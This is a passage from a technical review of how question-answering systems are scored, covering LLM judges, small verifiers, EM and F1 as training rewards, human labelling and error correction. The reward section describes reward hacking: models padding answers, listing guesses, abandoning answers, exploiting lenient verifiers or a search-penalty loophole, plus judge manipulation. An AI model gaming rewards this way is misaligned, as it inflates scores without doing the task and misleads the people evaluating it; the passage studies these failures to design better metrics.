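Running the same judge again usually changes the average score very little. *ListQA* scored three models five times each with one judge, and no model's average varied by more than 0.0017. Scores for individual answers were less stable, with 10% to 14% of the lists receiving different scores in different runs.

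Replacing the judge can change the score much more. In Ho and colleagues' study, the older Mistral 7B scored 57.9, 65.6 or 80.5 on Quoref, depending on which of the three judges marked its answers. On *ListQA*, four judges gave Claude Opus 4.6 scores between 0.345 and 0.362. That range is small, but it is four times the gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 under the standard judge. A score from an LLM judge therefore means little without the judge's name and version, and two systems' scores are comparable only if the same judge marked both.

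People can also manipulate a judge deliberately, by writing text that leads it to give a higher score.

### Small trained verifiers

A small model that anyone can download avoids some of these problems, since it costs little to run and doesn't change unless its user replaces it. *ListQA* got nearly the same results from a judge with 4 billion parameters as from its standard judge, which has 120 billion. Other researchers have trained still smaller models, often called verifiers, whose only task is to decide whether an answer agrees with a reference.

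Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a verifier with 210 million parameters on about a million answers that a much larger language model had labelled. The input is the question, the reference and the candidate. It takes about 200 milliseconds per answer on a laptop processor, so 10,000 answers take a little over half an hour. The table shows how often each method agreed with the larger model's labels:

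| Dataset | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | Qwen 3 14B as judge | Gemma 3 12B as judge | Small verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 75.6% | 86.3% | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 72.3% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 89.3% |
| CoQA | 67.0% | 80.9% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| DROP | 77.0% | 89.5% | 92.5% | 88.2% |

The verifier beat both judges on HotpotQA and SQuAD, which were part of its training data, but fell behind Gemma on CoQA and DROP, which weren't. It also learned from the same model that supplied the correct labels for this test, so some of its lead may come from copying how that model labels answers, including its mistakes. The verifier is still 11 to 21 points better than word overlap on all four datasets.

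Training a judge for a different task doesn't help much. JudgeLM, a family of models trained to grade answers from 1 to 10, did worse than word overlap on all four datasets, even in its largest version, which has 33 billion parameters.

In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to find the final answer in a long response and compare it with the reference. Their data covers short answers as well as mathematics, multiple choice and classification. GPT-4o labelled the examples twice, and people then checked every test example. All the verifiers were more than 95% accurate, including on datasets they hadn't trained on, and the 3-billion-parameter version judged answers better overall than GPT-4o.

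*VerifyBench* (2025) warns that training may make verifiers too tolerant of wrong answers. This matters more when a verifier also provides the reward for training another model, as *CompassVerifier* (2025) proposes, because that model can learn to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

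## Using exact match or F1 as a training reward

When researchers use EM or F1 only to test a model, a flaw in the score makes the results misleading but doesn't change the model. When the score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model attempts each training question, often several times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If lists of guesses score higher than they should, the model will learn to write lists. This is reward hacking, where the reward goes up without the model getting better at the task.

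Most of the evidence comes from models that learn to search. The model reads a question and writes a search query, and a program inserts the retrieved passages. The model then searches again or writes a final answer between two markers. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the text between the markers, which a scoring program normalises and compares with the reference. Search-R1, a common baseline for this work, uses EM as the reward. Many later systems use F1, and Wan and colleagues list seven of them.

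### What each score encourages

The table shows scores for five answers to "What causes precipitation to fall?", where the reference is "gravity". Containment match and token recall share a column because they give the same score when the reference is one word.

| Type of answer | Candidate | EM | Containment or recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | gravity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Padded | Precipitation falls because gravity pulls it down | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
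| List of guesses | gravity, wind, heat, pressure | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Wrong | wind | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | I don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 |

EM does not reward a model for padding its answers. Containment and recall do, because extra words never lower the score and may include the reference. F1 penalizes extra words, but here it still scores the list higher than the correct sentence, and a model that is unsure of the answer can raise its expected F1 by listing guesses. None of these scores distinguishes a refusal from a wrong answer.

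### Rewards that led to longer answers

In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to search, using a second language model in place of the search engine. They report that in preliminary experiments, an "exact match" reward often led to very long answers, which had a better chance of including the correct one, so they switched to F1.

Strict EM can't explain the padding, because padded answers score zero under it. Containment match would encourage padding, so the reward was probably containment match under another name. Sun and colleagues do define EM strictly, but for testing their finished models. Their experience is therefore better evidence against containment match than against EM.

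The padding and lists of guesses described earlier come from *MaskSearch*, which compared three rewards on a model with 7 billion parameters. One was token recall and another was recall with a length penalty, whose formula helps explain the lists:

reward = recall − 0.2 × log₂(candidate length / (8 × reference length))

The logarithm is limited to values from 0 to 4, so an answer can be eight times as long as the reference without a penalty. Each doubling after that subtracts 0.2 until the logarithm reaches 4. If the reference is one word, a model can list eight one-word guesses with no penalty, or sixteen with a penalty of 0.2. If one of the eight guesses were right, F1 would be only 2/9, or about 0.22.

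The third reward was a yes-or-no verdict from a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B. It beat the recall reward by 34.71 points and the penalised recall reward by 19.48. The same judge also scored the results, which favours the model trained on its verdicts, but this bias is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. The comparison didn't include F1, so it doesn't show that a judge is a better reward than F1.

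### Exact match against F1

Experiments comparing EM with F1 have produced conflicting results. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require two to four linked facts. They tested three rewards, which were EM, F1, and F1 with a floor of 0.1 for a properly formatted answer that shared no words with the reference. They trained with each reward three times, using different random seeds, and kept everything else the same.

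The test set had 51,713 questions from seven datasets. Over the first 180 training steps, which all nine runs completed, EM was the worst of the three rewards for every seed, even when the results were measured by EM. The best run raised average EM from 9.2% before training to 35.2%. The best saved version of each model was chosen using the same test questions, so the scores for all three rewards are probably a little high.

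The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), suggests why EM did badly. The model made five attempts at each question, and GRPO gave each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the five) / standard deviation of the five

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all five attempts get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model has a 9.2% chance of an exact match on each attempt, all five will fail 62% of the time. With a 40% chance, all five will get the same reward only 9% of the time. Real questions vary in difficulty, which makes both percentages higher. F1 can still rank the attempts when none of them is an exact match.

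But F1 can also rank a wrong answer first, and GRPO makes this worse. Wan and colleagues give the example of a composer born on "2 June 1943", for whom the answer "June 3, 1943" has an F1 of 0.67. If the other four attempts share no words with the reference, the wrong date gets an advantage of 2 and the others get −0.5. A correct date in its place would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between its reward and the others. Even if one of the other four attempts is exactly right, the wrong date still gets a positive advantage of 0.79. Rewarding the wrong date may help if the model found the right page and misread the day, but not if it guessed.

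Jayadas and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, R1-Searcher, in which F1 also did better than EM. The comparison was a side experiment with a single seed, so it adds only a little support.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, got the opposite result. They trained two Qwen2.5 models in the Search-R1 setting, using questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The table gives the averages over seven test datasets:

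| Model size | Reward | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 |
| 7 billion | EM | 42.2 | 49.6 |
| 7 billion | F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 |
| 3 billion | F1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| 3 billion | EM | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| 3 billion | F1 with penalties | 32.1 | 40.0 |

Training on plain F1 gave worse results than training on EM, even when measured by F1, though the difference was slight for the smaller model. In the first 250 steps, while training was stable, answers under the F1 reward were 18% longer on average. Later the score fell sharply because the model stopped giving final answers, though its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly steady.

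Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer earns 0, the same as a wrong one, so the model can stop answering without penalty. They fixed the problem by subtracting 0.1 from the reward if the model didn't search and another 0.1 if it didn't answer. With these penalties, training with F1 as the reward overtook training with EM.

The explanation seems incomplete. EM also gives 0 to both missing and wrong answers, while F1 sometimes gives a wrong answer partial credit, so a model should have more reason to keep answering under F1. The comparison also leaves out an EM reward with the same penalties, so the final lead over the EM reward, only 0.7 EM points for the larger model, could come from the penalties rather than from F1.

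Jayadas and colleagues used plain F1 without such protection in three of their runs, and their model kept answering. They conclude that neither model size nor the 0.1 floor explains the difference, and that nobody yet knows what triggers the collapse. The two studies also used different training questions and learning algorithms. F1 probably helps most when exact matches are rare, as with a very small model on hard questions, but these experiments aren't enough to confirm that.

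### Rewards in 2026 search agents

Xu and colleagues describe the use of F1 as close to standard, and several 2026 systems still train on it. *SE-Search* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses F1 instead of EM as the answer reward for a 3-billion-parameter model that keeps notes while it searches. It adds a bonus of 0.1 if the notes contain the reference. The model could get this bonus by copying whole documents into its notes, but the bonus is only a tenth of the reward for a perfect answer.

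The test results are in EM, which is a useful check on a model trained with F1 because a list of guesses earns no credit under EM. Adding the full set of rewards raised average EM from 39.4% to 41.0%. That set also includes rewards for searching and for correct formatting, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from F1.

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce unnecessary searches. They chose F1 because it gives a "smoother accuracy signal" than a right-or-wrong score. When they penalized every search by a fixed amount, the model searched too little, and its performance collapsed around step 250. They then penalized only searches that seemed unnecessary, and only if the answer had an F1 of 1. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 48.7% of questions correctly with 0.97 searches per question, while the most accurate rival answered 49.8% correctly with 2.19.

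This rule has a possible loophole. Adding a harmless word to a perfect two-word answer lowers its F1 from 1 to 0.8 but also removes the search penalty. A model would therefore receive a higher reward by adding the word whenever the penalty was greater than 0.2.

Other developers have replaced word overlap with a language model judge. Wan and colleagues did this for a 7-billion-parameter agent that searches the live web, and changed nothing else. Over three runs, the judge reward gave much better results than F1. One reason may be that their F1 program gave 0 to "56,000" when the reference was "56000", and to "Second" when the reference was "2". Rewards like these teach a model to use a particular format and penalise correct answers in other formats.

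Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied the rewards, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more expensive model from the same family, marked the tests. The two agreed on 97.62% of 1,176 answers. Wan and colleagues checked the 28 disagreements by hand and found that Flash-Lite had wrongly accepted 4 answers and wrongly rejected 11. The low number of false acceptances is encouraging, since those are the errors a model can learn to exploit. But this check can't reveal wrong answers that both judges accepted, and a model may learn to produce more of those during training.

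Wan and colleagues also tried giving a small reward for any properly formatted final answer that the judge marked wrong. This is much like the 0.1 floor and the penalty for not answering, but here it made almost no difference. It may matter only when a model has started leaving questions unanswered.

A yes-or-no judge shares a weakness with EM, since it gives every attempt at a question the same reward when all of them are right or all are wrong. Wan and colleagues found this happened on a considerable share of their questions. They had the model attempt each question 256 times and kept only those of medium difficulty, which for their original training data meant those the model got right between 2.5% and 50% of the time.

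*LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) gets partial credit from the judge instead. The judge rates each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the program multiplies the rating by 0.9. The reward can therefore separate a partly correct answer from a wrong one without counting shared words. The model also gets a bonus of up to 15% for using its search tools, but only if its answer earns some credit. The bonus is too small to make up for a worse answer. An answer rated 0.5 gets 0.52 with the full bonus, while one rated 0.75 gets 0.68 without any bonus.

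Their 9-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% on XBench, a test of web search, up from 51.1% before training. They also changed how much earlier text the model could see while searching, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the judge.

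## Choosing a metric and checking it against people

Anyone comparing systems on a dataset has to choose a metric that suits the answers, then check how often it is wrong. Many researchers skip the check. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* surveys 67 papers on measuring language models' uncertainty about their output. Of these, 61 used a program to mark answers right or wrong, but only 14 of those compared the program's results with people's judgments.

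### A first choice for each kind of answer

The choice depends mainly on how many ways there are to write a correct answer.

| Answers | First choice | Guard | Likely remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed choices | EM on the chosen option | Count unreadable outputs separately, and don't let the program delete the option "A" | Rejects a right choice in the wrong format |
| Numbers and dates | Compare values in one format and unit | Keep minus signs, decimal points and units | Rejects a format the program can't read |
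| Names | EM with a list of alternative names | Read a sample of the list for wrong entries | Rejects a name missing from the list |
| Short phrases from a passage | F1 with several references | Read high-scoring answers that aren't exact matches | Gives credit to an answer with one crucial word wrong |
| Lists | Match items one to one, then compute precision and recall | Count extra items as errors, and check the order if it matters | Pairs an item with the wrong reference |
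| Sentences | LLM judge with the question and reference | Check a sample by hand for each system | Accepts invented details or rejects long answers |

If a dataset mixes several of these kinds of answer, scoring each kind separately is better than using one metric for all of them. Li and colleagues found that PEDANTS agreed with people on 90% of answers involving alternative names but only 75% of those involving numbers, a difference that a single average would not show.

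Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, reviewed how well automatic metrics follow human ratings and likewise recommend choosing by task. They found that no metric does best everywhere and that newer metrics don't always beat older ones. In one study of generated code that they cite, exact match and edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one string into another) followed human ratings most closely, while BLEU-4 failed to measure correctness.

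For lists, *ListQA* also has a simpler score that looks for each reference item anywhere in the response, so a system gets credit for the right items even if it didn't format them as a list. The annotators marked which questions need their items in order, such as one about the first eight presidents of the US Senate.

For sentence-length answers, the judge's prompt should include rules for predictable disputes. The prompt in *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of reading long documents, has rules for numbers, units and the order of lists, and tells the judge to count refusals as incorrect. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) gives its judge the full response but not the document, because a judge that can't read a scanned page may report that a correct answer was made up. Withholding the document is a sensible default when the reference answer is enough to grade the response, but it would not help with "women"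 for "Queen Bees", where the judge needs the passage.

### Labelling a sample

The next step is to have people mark a sample of the answers. Suppose a system answers 2,000 questions and EM accepts 1,200 of the answers. The sample must include some of the 1,200 accepted answers as well as some of the 800 rejected ones. Labelling only rejected answers would reveal correct answers that EM rejected (false rejections) but none of the wrong answers that it accepted (false credits).

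One way is to pick 200 accepted answers and 200 rejected ones at random. Suppose people find that 199 of the accepted answers and 128 of the rejected ones are correct. Each labelled answer in the accepted group stands for six answers (1,200 / 200), and each one in the rejected group stands for four (800 / 200). Scaling up gives estimates for the whole test:

| | Correct according to people | Wrong according to people | Total |
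|---|---|---|---|
| EM accepts | 1,194 | 6 | 1,200 |
| EM rejects | 512 | 288 | 800 |
| Total | 1,706 | 294 | 2,000 |

The system's accuracy is therefore about 85%, with a margin of error of about 3 points, although its EM is 60%. Two other figures describe the metric's errors:

sensitivity = correct answers accepted / all correct answers = 1,194 / 1,706 = 70%

specificity = wrong answers rejected / all wrong answers = 288 / 294 = 98%

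Without the scaling, the sensitivity would wrongly come out as 199 / 327, or 61%, because the sample contains a larger share of rejected answers than the test does. A simple random sample of 400 answers would need no scaling, but its margin of error would be a little wider, about 3.5 points.

The people who label the answers should see the question, the reference and, for reading comprehension, the passage. They should not see the system's name or the metric's score, since either could sway them. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis by AI agents, used this kind of blind check on 450 answers, and people agreed with the benchmark's judge on 93.11% of them. The judge had accepted 22 wrong answers and rejected 9 correct ones, so it counted 13 too many as correct, which raised the score on these answers by 2.9 percentage points.

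At least two people should label some of the same answers, since a metric can't be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, two annotators had a kappa of 0.88 on TriviaQA but 0.75 on deliberately ambiguous questions. A low kappa often means that the instructions or questions need work before anyone concludes that the metric is at fault. Researchers also need a rule for disagreements between annotators. In *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as correct only if both annotators accepted it, which is stricter than having a third person decide.

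Labeling a few answers to each of many questions is better than labeling many systems' answers to a few questions. Libovický and colleagues noticed that their judge kept making mistakes on the same questions, such as those about the singer Karel Gott, whichever model had answered. Ten systems' answers to 20 questions therefore provide less evidence than one answer to each of 200 questions.

Counting F1's false credits and false rejections requires a cut-off, and Ho and colleagues' results show how much the choice matters. The same is true of other overlap scores. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, ROUGE-L was among the good metrics for one model's TriviaQA answers with a cut-off of 0.1, but only among the medium ones with 0.3. Anyone who tunes a cut-off on labelled answers should test it on different labelled answers.

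### Why one correlation is not enough

Many papers summarise a metric's quality as a single correlation with human ratings, but that correlation can measure two different things. A system-level correlation compares systems' average scores and shows whether the metric ranks the systems as people do. An answer-level correlation shows whether the metric scores good answers higher than bad ones.

*CUS-QA* reports both. Its questions are about local facts from Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, and most of the reference answers are short noun phrases. These are the results for questions without pictures:

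| Metric | System-level correlation | Answer-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| chrF | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.48 |

chrF counts shared sequences of characters instead of words, which helps with languages such as Czech, where the endings of words change. (The two columns use different kinds of correlation, so they are only roughly comparable.) The overlap scores ranked the systems fairly well, probably because so many answers contain names, but were much weaker on single answers, where errors can't average out. The judge was better at both tasks. But Libovický and colleagues compared only a handful of systems, so swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes the system-level figure noticeably, and they didn't test EM or token F1.

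A metric can also correlate highly with people's scores while consistently scoring too low or too high. *Judge's Verdict* gives the example of a judge that scores answers about 0.3 lower than people do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people could be 0.95 while its kappa was only 0.45. This bias does little harm when ranking systems if it is the same for all of them, but it makes the scores wrong as estimates of accuracy.

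*Judge's Verdict* tests 54 LLM judges on 1,994 answers, each rated by three people. About a third of the answers come from SQuAD 2.0 and HotpotQA. To pass the first test, a judge needs a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human rating, and 36 judges passed. To pass the second, a judge's kappa with the three people must be close to or higher than their kappa with one another, which averaged 0.80. Only 27 judges passed both tests. GPT-4o, for example, passed the first with a correlation of 0.82 but failed the second with a kappa of 0.73.

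Some of the nine failures were narrow. Mixtral 8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754, while Qwen 2.5 32B passed with 0.753, because the threshold varies slightly by judge. With a looser but still common threshold, 33 judges would have passed. The result is good evidence that correlation and agreement differ, but weak evidence against any one judge near the threshold.

Overlap scores can agree well with human grades even on long answers. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had three people grade each of 45 solutions to German law exam cases without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The correlations with the average grade were 0.70 for BLEU, 0.68 for ROUGE and 0.72 for METEOR, close to the LLM judge's 0.76.

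This is probably because German law students learn to write solutions in a fixed order, citing the same statutes and stating the same definitions, so good solutions share a lot of wording. The graders also worked from the reference solution, which may have led them to favour answers similar to it. On 531 short legal questions, where answers follow less of a template, the overlap scores' correlations with an LLM judge were only 0.13 to 0.33. No people graded those answers, so errors in the judge's scores may partly explain the low correlations. It would still be risky to use BLEU on free-form answers in general based on the results from 45 exam solutions.

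Plain percentage agreement gives credit even to a metric that returns the same verdict every time, as EM did on the SQuAD near misses. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by Youden's J instead:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A metric that accepts everything has a J of 0, and a perfect one has a J of 1. In the 2,000-answer example, EM's J is 0.70 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.68. If a metric has the same error rates on two systems' answers, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by J. With EM, a true lead of 10 points would look like 6.8 points.

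### Correcting a score

Once the error rates are known, they can be used to correct the metric's score on answers that nobody has labelled. The score has two parts, the correct answers that the metric accepts and the wrong answers that it accepts by mistake:

share accepted = sensitivity × accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − accuracy)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the accuracy, which gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

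accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the same system answers a new set of similar questions and EM again accepts 60%. With the error rates from before,

accuracy = (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.58 / 0.68 = 85%

EM accepted 70% of the correct answers, which is 59.7% of all answers, and 2% of the wrong ones, which is another 0.3%, and these add up to the 60% it accepted overall.

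The error rates are estimates, so the result is less certain than it looks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the error rates were estimated from 300 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the new test has 2,000 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 93%. Treating the error rates as exact would give a misleadingly narrow interval of about 82% to 88%.

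If people labeled 400 of the new answers, the margin of error would be only about 3.5 points, without any correction. Lee and colleagues worked out when a fixed number of labels is better used for the correction than for scoring new answers directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to be better, even with unlimited test questions. EM's sensitivity on free-form answers is often far below that, so the correction is most useful when the labels already exist or the metric is accurate.

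### When error rates differ between systems

The correction assumes that the metric makes the same errors on the new answers as on the labelled ones. This is often untrue when the new answers come from a different system, because EM marks more correct answers wrong when a system writes in sentences than when it writes single words.

Suppose a second system gives short answers, so that EM accepts 95% of its correct ones and still rejects 98% of its wrong ones. If its true accuracy is 70%, its EM is 67%, which already puts it ahead of the first system's 60%. Correcting its score with the first system's error rates makes things worse:

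(0.67 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 96%

Using its own error rates gives 70%. The shared correction makes a system that is 15 points worse appear 11 points better.

This also happens with LLM judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points below Qwen. A correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that ruled out a tie.

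Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, meaning the judge barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. No formula can make up for that, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. PPI++ did better. It starts with the accuracy that people found in a labelled sample of each system's answers, then adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's scores on the full test and on the sample. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points.

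Error rates can vary by language too. On *CUS-QA*'s questions about Czechia, the Llama judge wrongly credited 2% of all answers in Czech and 8% of all answers in English. So each system needs its own labelled sample, and so does any large group of answers that will get its own score. If J turns out similar for all systems, later comparisons can share the labels, but Fiedler warns that even small differences can produce a false winner when the systems are nearly tied.

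### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret a score or repeat the test:

- The scoring program and its version, including the clean-up rules. "The country is Sweden" has an F1 of 0.5 against "Sweden" if the program removes "the" and 0.4 if it doesn't.
- The number of references per question. In summarisation, *References Matter* (2025) found that adding references to one dataset brought automatic scores closer to human ratings, so the number affects how far to trust a score as well as how high it is.
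- The prompt that the systems received. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on questions about long conversations with three different prompts. Its F1 was 18.7%, 36.1% or 52.9%, with the highest score coming from a prompt that asked for terse answers.
- EM beside F1, even when an LLM judge supplies the main score. *MUDDLE* reports all three, because anyone can reproduce the first two exactly.
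- The judge's name, version, prompt and settings. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* fixes both the judge and its reasoning effort, and warns that its scores aren't comparable with those of the first version, which used a different metric. The new scores are higher for the same system, especially on lists and free text.
- The size of the labelled sample, how well the people agreed, and the metric's sensitivity and specificity for each system.
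- A confidence interval for each score and for each difference between systems.

The interval for a difference between two systems should be based on a question-by-question comparison. Suppose two systems answer the same 1,000 questions, with 80% and 77% correct. If they differ on only 100 questions, with the first right on 65 and the second on 35, the margin of error for the 3-point gap is about 2 points. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a margin of 3.6 points, which is larger than the gap. These margins account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the metric's error rates are uncertain or differ between the systems, the interval has to be wider, and Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the best result.
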